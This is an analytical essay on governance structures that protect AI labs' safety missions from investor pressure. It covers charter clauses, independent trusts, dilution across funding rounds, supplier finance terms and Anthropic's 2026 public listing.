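A $10 billion penalty might deter a small betrayal of the mission, but the hypothetical lab's dangerous model would bring in that much in two years. The penalty would have to grow with the lab's opportunities, and someone independent would have to decide when the lab had abandoned its mission. According to the chapter, a more basic obstacle is that few lenders would accept such terms.

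### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen compare the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but don't rank them. They call such structures "conflict-laden" and propose that company law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. The conflicts they describe aren't only between safety and profit. Anthropic, for example, set up a $100 million fund with the venture firm Menlo Ventures to invest in startups that use its technology. A startup backed by the fund might hesitate to switch to a competitor's better model. No option in the table addresses this conflict.

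A legal requirement has two advantages over all seven options. Shareholders can't vote to abolish it, and every competitor bears the same cost, so investors can't avoid it by choosing another lab. But company law differs between American states, so a lab might move to another state unless several states or the federal government adopted the rule.

The proposal would do less to help the committee resist pressure. If shareholders choose the directors and the committee can only advise, the committee would protect the mission little better than a charter clause. Its membership matters too. When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's safety committee in August 2024, Altman was still a member, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. A useful law would have to exclude managers from the committee, give it a veto and stop the rest of the board from replacing its members for using it.

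Gadinis (2026) also wants more than a statement of purpose, writing that "Anthropic’s mission needs machinery". The ranking supports the view that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation matters more than Anthropic's public benefit status, although Axios called the status the bigger deal in June. OpenAI's operating company has the same status, but the Foundation's power to choose its directors binds it much more firmly.

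### Tallarita on Anthropic's filing

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. In 2023 he wrote that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much money. He and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued that directors favour shareholders because investors appoint them and often tie their pay to the share price. This supports scoring a guardian's power to appoint directors above a legal duty. It also suggests that a lab with an independent trust should avoid paying the trust's directors mainly in shares.

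Tallarita discussed Anthropic's filing in a November interview, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). He and Frazier considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit, looking at the company's public benefit status, its financially disinterested trustees and its share classes.

The table scores these features separately, but at Anthropic they affect each other. The founders' votes make it harder for investors to remove the trust and easier for the founders to resist the trustees. The combination could therefore constrain investors more than any single option would, while constraining the founders only weakly.

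The larger disagreement is about how much any private structure can achieve. Tallarita argued in 2023 that good corporate governance can help for a while, but governments must take responsibility for catastrophic risks, as they do for nuclear weapons. On this view, even the highest-scoring option is a temporary measure. The ranking is consistent with this view because it compares the options only with each other, not with regulation.

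*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to question the scores for independence. It defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and requires that the person have something to lose by failing to act. Trustees with no financial stake score well in the table because they wouldn't gain from a dangerous release, but they may also have nothing to lose by allowing one.

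Giving trustees shares would be a poor solution because it would reward them for approving profitable releases. A lab could instead require trustees to publish their reasons when they let a disputed release go ahead, which would put their reputations at risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested that power. The OpenAI committee's delays meet part of this standard, while Anthropic's trustees have no comparable public record.

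### What no shareholder structure can do

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic would not allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. It chose the designation, which is effectively a government blacklist.

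On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

None of the seven options could have prevented this. Founders with a majority of the votes can support a chief executive who refuses the government's demands, and a trust or foundation can replace directors who give in. But shareholders cannot make the Pentagon buy Claude or lift the designation. If Congress or a court ordered the company to provide a service, its directors would have to obey, regardless of any commitment to humanity in its charter.

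A mission lock can still affect how a lab responds. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give up a government contract and cite the public's interests, and a guardian can protect them from shareholders who want the revenue. This may keep the lab from doing something it considers wrong, but the government can then hire a competitor with fewer objections.

A firm lock might even make the conflict with the government worse. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Officials could see more risk in a supplier whose independent guardian can halt a model, especially if its managers can't promise that the guardian won't.

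Investors also have to consider this political risk. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put it beside founder control in the headline of their report on Anthropic's filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. The capital cost scores exclude it because it depends more on the lab's policies and the government of the day than on who owns the shares.

Governments can also change the laws that a mission lock depends on, as Delaware did in 2020 when it made public benefit status easier to drop.

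## Combining structures from founding to public listing

No single structure protects a mission against every threat, so a lab will usually need several. It also has to decide when to adopt each one, because every funding round brings in investors whose consent it may need to adopt the next.

### Four funding rounds

Suppose a new lab sells 20% of its shares in each of its first two funding rounds and 15% in each of the next two. Every share carries one vote, and the original holders (the founders and early staff) buy none of the new shares. After four rounds they own

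0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 46.2%

| Stage | Money raised | Total raised | Original holders' stake | What their votes can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding | None | None | 100% | Pass anything |
| Round 1, 20% sold | $10 million | $10 million | 80% | Win majority and two-thirds votes |
| Round 2, 20% sold | $50 million | $60 million | 64% | Win majority votes |
| Round 3, 15% sold | $300 million | $360 million | 54.4% | Win majority votes |
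| Round 4, 15% sold | $1.5 billion | $1.86 billion | 46.2% | Block two-thirds votes |

The original holders lose their majority in the fourth round, but the founders may lose theirs sooner. If the founders began with 70% of the shares and the early staff with 30%, the founders fall to 44.8% in the second round and then need the staff's support to form a majority.

If changing the mission clause takes two-thirds of the votes, the original holders can still block a change with 46.2%. If the lab keeps selling 15% in each round, they keep that power until the seventh round, so the higher threshold protects the clause for about three more rounds.

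Dilution does not affect a guardian with a separate class of shares. If a trust's single share elects three of the five directors, it still elects three after the fourth funding round. But investors with a majority of the ordinary votes might try to enlarge the board to seven, which would put the trust's three directors in a minority. A charter should therefore give the trust a majority of the board, not a fixed number of seats. Anthropic's charter does this, according to the company's prospectus. A charter should also require the trust's consent to any change in the trust's powers, including a change made through a merger.

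### What to install at each stage

Founders should protect the mission before the first funding round, when preferred stockholders usually gain a say over charter changes, although the table may suggest that they have until the fourth.

Before that round, the founders should put four things in the charter:

- a public benefit clause that takes two-thirds of the votes to change or to escape through a merger
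- a veto share whose independent holder can block a change to the purpose or to a guardian's powers
- a class of shares that lets a trust elect some directors now and a majority later
- a rule that passes any extra founder votes to the trust when the founders leave.

The veto share and the trust's shares should belong to different bodies. If one body held both, its members could give up all its powers at once, much as the OpenAI Foundation's board can give up its special shares.

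In later funding rounds, the lab mainly has to avoid bargaining these protections away. It can sell non-voting shares to suppliers, and it should pay for the trust to have its own technical staff before the lab trains its first dangerous model. Any powers set to take effect later should be in force before a listing. The lab should also ask shareholders to approve any remaining changes while it still has few shareholders, as Anthropic did with its founders' special share.

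### Powers that start later

There are good reasons to phase in a guardian's power over the board. A young lab's guardians are untested, and its models are probably less dangerous than its later ones will be. Investors also object less to a distant power. If they expect an override to cost them 2% of the lab's value and want a return of 15% a year, the same loss five years later reduces today's price by only half as much:

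2% / 1.15⁵ = 1.0%

In the example, the trust might elect one of five directors from the first round, two from the second and three from the third. The mission clause, the veto share and the trust's right to information should all apply from the start. Otherwise shareholders could cancel them before they take effect.

The trigger for each step can be a date or an amount of funding. A date is easy to check but doesn't account for how fast the lab grows, so a successful lab might train a dangerous model two years before its guardian has a majority. A funding trigger follows the lab's growth, but managers can postpone it by leasing computers or borrowing from suppliers instead of selling shares. The charter should therefore count debt and leases as funding, and each power should take effect at the set date or funding amount, whichever comes first.

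A trigger of $300 million or four years would give the trust its board majority in the third round at the latest, while the original holders still had 54.4% of the votes. With a trigger of $2 billion and no deadline, neither the trust nor the original holders would control the board after the fourth round. Investors could then elect directors who oppose the trust, and could press for its abolition.

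A trigger also achieves nothing if the guardian leaves its new seats empty. Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but it left one of those seats vacant for months. A charter could let the trust's remaining directors fill a vacant seat after 30 days, until the trustees choose someone.

### What venture capital did to six social startups

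Early legal protection may not be enough if investors' money changes what everyone in the company pays attention to. In *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, Aguirre (2025) studied this at six startups with social goals and outside investors. The fieldwork took more than five years and included about 150 interviews with staff, founders, investors and acquirers, as well as hundreds of documents. Most interviews were at a kitchen software company that the study calls Pantry Mate. Aguirre spent a month in its offices in early 2020, then observed its meetings remotely until January 2025.

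After taking venture money, all six companies shifted their attention from social goals to fast growth and a profitable exit. Venture funds need this growth because about 6% of their investments produce about 60% of their returns.

Pantry Mate wanted to reduce food waste and stress at work. It raised more than $14 million from an ordinary venture firm and an impact investor, which seeks social benefits as well as profit. The company later laid off its head of sustainability, which dismayed the impact investor. It also dropped a four-day working week after three months, although the founders supported the policy and staff said it helped them. Employees explained such decisions by saying that they worked for a venture-backed company. Another startup had planned to sell fresh food in rich areas and use the profits to serve poor ones. After it took venture investment, which eventually exceeded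 $100 million, it served only the rich areas.

Buffer, which makes social media software, is the strongest case against relying on legal control. It sold only about 6% of its shares, for $3.5 million, gave investors no board seat and chose a lead investor with social aims. The founder still came under pressure after choosing slower, profitable growth. Buffer eventually spent $3.3 million, about half its cash, to buy out nearly all of its venture investors.

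Aguirre concludes that contracts could not protect Buffer from the venture model. But Buffer kept its social goals, and its founder could choose the buyout because investors did not control the board. The company also used a contract term agreed when the investors bought their shares. Legal control gave the founder a way out of the venture model, though it did not remove the pressure. A frontier lab does not have this option because it could never afford to buy out investors whose shares are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

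Buffer's treatment of its staff is easier to copy. It used some of its venture funding to let employees sell shares early, so they had less reason to want a quick sale of the company. A lab could hold small share sales for staff every few months. A guardian's decision would then threaten only the next sale, whereas OpenAI's staff had one very large sale at stake in November 2023.

The study is better at explaining how drift happens than at showing how often it does. Aguirre chose the companies for their variety, none had listed on a stock exchange, and there was no comparison group without outside investors. A shortage of cash might have led to some of the same decisions under any owner. Pantry Mate's layoffs, for example, came when startups everywhere were struggling to raise money.

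Aguirre proposes paying fund managers partly for social results, with independent checks throughout a fund's life. One impact investor in the study had promised to donate part of its profits if it missed its social targets, but had not clearly defined those targets beforehand. A lab that wants to link investors' or executives' pay to safety should define the measures before it takes the money, when nobody yet knows which definition would favor their own interests.

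### DeepMind's attempt after its sale

DeepMind, a London AI lab, sought much of its protection after Google had bought all of its shares in 2014. According to 9to5Google, which summarised a report in the magazine *1843*, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally, and it gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

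DeepMind's leaders wanted a stronger arrangement than a contract with their owner. For years they negotiated for an independent legal structure, perhaps like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May. By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. Google owned the company and covered its losses, so the founders could threaten to resign but could not turn to other investors.

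The original conditions may not have held either. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, calls DeepMind's sale to Google a cautionary tale. It discusses the researcher Alex Turner, who resigned after trying to stop Google from letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary argues that Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had sold the company on condition that nothing like this would happen. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding promise.

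DeepMind might have been able to stay independent. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. DeepMind's founders had no way to know this in 2014, but they could have refused to complete the sale until the independent structure existed. They gave up that bargaining power when they signed.

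### Suppliers and lenders as a second source of control

A lab can withhold votes from its investors and still have its choices limited by what it owes suppliers and lenders. A charter governs shareholders and directors, but the company owes its rent regardless of who sits on the board. Hoffman and colleagues put Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion.

Anthropic signs contracts for computing power years before it needs the capacity. Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for computing power from 2027. Its finance chief called the agreement the company's largest computing commitment so far and said the company was keeping up with "unprecedented growth". Annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in a few months, so waiting to sign would also have been risky.

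The company filed many of its supplier contracts with its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes several of them, and Zinner adds the terms with AMD, a chipmaker:

| Supplier | Finance for Anthropic | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes, a form of loan | Pays only the rent on equipment leased from Broadcom |
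| Google | Up to $30 billion | Google can make it depend on revenue targets |
| Amazon | $15 billion still available in July 2026 | Depends partly on computing capacity; includes a 12% limit on Amazon's stake |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion in share purchases | Depends on the delivery and use of AMD's chips |

Broadcom's notes replace rent payments, so Anthropic receives no cash from them. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, normally at 9% a year but at 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. If Anthropic covers $1 billion of rent this way, it owes about $1.56 billion after five years at the normal rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

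Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. The last $15 billion expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to AllMind. If the November listing counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029 to meet the conditions.

The 12% limit on Amazon's stake does not cap everything Amazon owns. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the listing. The limit may be a percentage of a larger total that includes shares promised to staff, or it may cover only some of Amazon's purchases. A lab that wants a firm ceiling on a powerful supplier's stake should define it as a percentage of outstanding shares and apply it to all purchases.

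Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so these contracts probably give them more influence than their shares do. But Zinner points out that a supplier's rights are not evidence that it has put pressure on the company.

### What happens to the contracts if guardians delay a model

Suppose the guardian of the imaginary lab blocks the dangerous model for a year. The lab's revenue that year is $17 billion instead of $22 billion, and it still owes $4 billion in rent for its computers. A supplier has promised the lab $10 billion once annual revenue reaches $20 billion, so the lab misses out on that money too. The delay therefore costs the lab $15 billion of cash that year, three times the lost revenue. The supplier's condition gives the guardian a much stronger reason to give way, even though the supplier has not voted or complained.

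A delay at Anthropic could have a similar effect. Nobody outside the companies knows how likely this is, because Anthropic redacted the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. A delay alone would presumably not breach the Broadcom contract, but a missed payment might.

A lab can soften the loss by using the idle chips to run its older models or test the new one more thoroughly, and it may be able to rent some of them to other companies. A large reserve helps even more. Anthropic had about $131 billion before its listing and, by Zinner's account, expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. Together, these are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months from October 2026.

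The listing also replaced some conditional finance with cash. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD $2.5 billion, and each purchase reduced the amount Anthropic could later draw from that supplier. Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get that $12.5 billion, so its guardians can delay a model without putting the money at risk. This protection is temporary because $451.6 billion of commitments fall due by the end of 2030, far more than the reserve can cover without strong revenue.

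Founders can reduce the danger by negotiating a pause clause. If the guardian certifies in writing that it has delayed a model for safety reasons, every revenue target and funding deadline moves back by the length of the delay. Without this certification, managers could blame safety for an ordinary commercial delay. Suppliers would probably charge for such a clause and might refuse to postpone rent. The lab can also seek conditions tied to chip deliveries rather than revenue, since a guardian's decision is less likely to affect deliveries. The guardian should be able to object to the largest contracts before managers sign them.

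### Anthropic's listing as a market test

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was the largest test so far of whether investors will buy shares in a company with a mission guardian. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), but on November 18 it announced a price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic reported that investors paid $119.5 billion before fees, including the private sale of non-voting shares.

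The shares closed their first day at about $97, 17% above the $83 offer price, and their second at $88.91. *Fortune* reported that they fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4.

Investors had plenty of warning about the structure. The front page of the prospectus describes it as "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" and refers readers to a separate section on the risks it creates. The filing also included the agreements behind the trust and the founders' company, as Rijo reports, so investors could read rules that had long been private. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document contains little about risks to the public, and suggests that AI companies should publish a second prospectus covering them. A guardian could require one without a change in the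 law.

The high share price is good evidence that a trust and founder control do not keep a lab out of the stock market, but the structure may still have lowered the price. Suppose investors would have paid $87.37 a share for the same company without a guardian, so that the actual price of $83 was a 5% discount. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering. At the higher price, it could have raised that amount by selling about 55 million fewer shares, worth about $4.8 billion. Those shares are only 0.3% of the company, so the existing owners would hardly have noticed the extra dilution.

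No one could have detected this discount in the market either. The share price fell about 8% between the first and second days of trading, when nothing about the trust had changed. Demand for large technology companies was also strong that year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, noted that the sale was larger than SpaceX's. SpaceX, with a controlling founder and no known mission guardian, had sold $75 billion of shares in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind. Investors were evidently willing to accept weak voting rights in both companies, and the trust may have made little difference either way.

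Investors have so far valued Anthropic under a trust that has never publicly cost them money. A better test of how they value the trust's control will come if Anthropic has to sell shares when demand is weak, or if the trust blocks something profitable.

### Three packages

The right combination depends mostly on how much money a lab needs and who can provide it:

| | Small research lab | Venture-backed lab | Lab about to list |
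| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main funding | Grants, donations and research contracts | Preferred stock without a profit cap, then supplier finance | Public shares, non-voting shares and supplier finance |
| Main protections | Control by a public charity | Charter clause, veto share and a trust whose board seats increase | The same protections with the trust's majority in force, plus founder votes that later pass to the trust |
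| What it gives up | Frontier models | Strong guardians in the early years, and some investors | Public shareholders' power to correct mistakes |
| Main danger | A later decision to grow, or one dominant donor | A cash crisis before the trust has its majority | Founders and trustees who make the same mistake |

#### A small research lab

A lab that spends $30 million a year on safety research can operate without investors. A nonprofit that qualifies as a public charity can own it outright, so nobody can buy the lab or demand a sale. Such a lab cannot train frontier models, but it can study models that other companies release.

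This package fails if the lab later decides it needs frontier-scale computing, as OpenAI did. The founders should plan for this by requiring any business the nonprofit creates to adopt the venture-backed package, without a profit cap, before accepting investment.

The other danger is a dominant donor. Someone who provides 70% of the budget can demand almost anything an investor could, without owning a share. The lab might limit each donor to a quarter of its income and keep a year's spending in reserve. The limit would mean turning down some large gifts, which a small lab will find difficult.

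#### A venture-backed lab

This lab adopts the four charter provisions before its first round and sells ordinary preferred stock. Investors can earn unlimited returns and elect some directors, but they know from the start that they will never control the board or force a sale, so some will refuse to invest. The lab also accepts a weak guardian for its first few years, when managers may make decisions that are hard to reverse.

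The package is most likely to fail in a down round. The lab might have three months of cash left and only one willing investor, who insists on abolishing the trust before the trust gains a majority. The holder of the veto share must choose between the mission lock and the lab's survival. If its instructions are fixed, it has to refuse and the lab may close, but if it has discretion, the investor will expect it to give way. A sensible compromise is to let the holder postpone the trust's next step once, for up to a year, but never cancel it.

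Even without a crisis, empty board seats or a staff revolt can weaken the trust. Regular share sales and early explanations to staff would make a revolt less likely, and neither requires changing the charter.

#### A lab about to list

Anthropic's arrangement is a reasonable starting point for a lab about to go public, although it leaves public shareholders almost no way to replace bad managers or reckless trustees.

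Zinner reports that one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval to fill, so the trust may be able to fill only three of the seven seats entirely as it chooses. A new lab should let its own trust freely choose a majority of the board. It should also prevent employees and founders from overruling the trust on safety decisions, and send disputes about the trust's powers to a fast, independent arbitrator.

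When founders or staff give shares to charities, a lab could also ask those charities to let the trust vote the shares permanently. Each gift would then give the trust slightly more power in ordinary shareholder votes. Rijo reports a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where two charities have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, permanent authority to vote their Anthropic shares.

Anthropic's employees lose their voting shares if they go to work for a rival. This sensible restriction keeps competitors' employees from voting on the company's affairs, but it will not prevent a walkout, because the shares have no economic value and departing staff will hardly miss them.

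The package fails if the founders and the trustees agree on a reckless plan, because nobody else has the votes to stop them. It can also fail slowly if revenue falls short for several years while the leases continue, because the lab will use up its reserve and need new money from suppliers or the market. The trustees would keep all their formal powers, but any delay they ordered might leave the lab unable to pay its rent.
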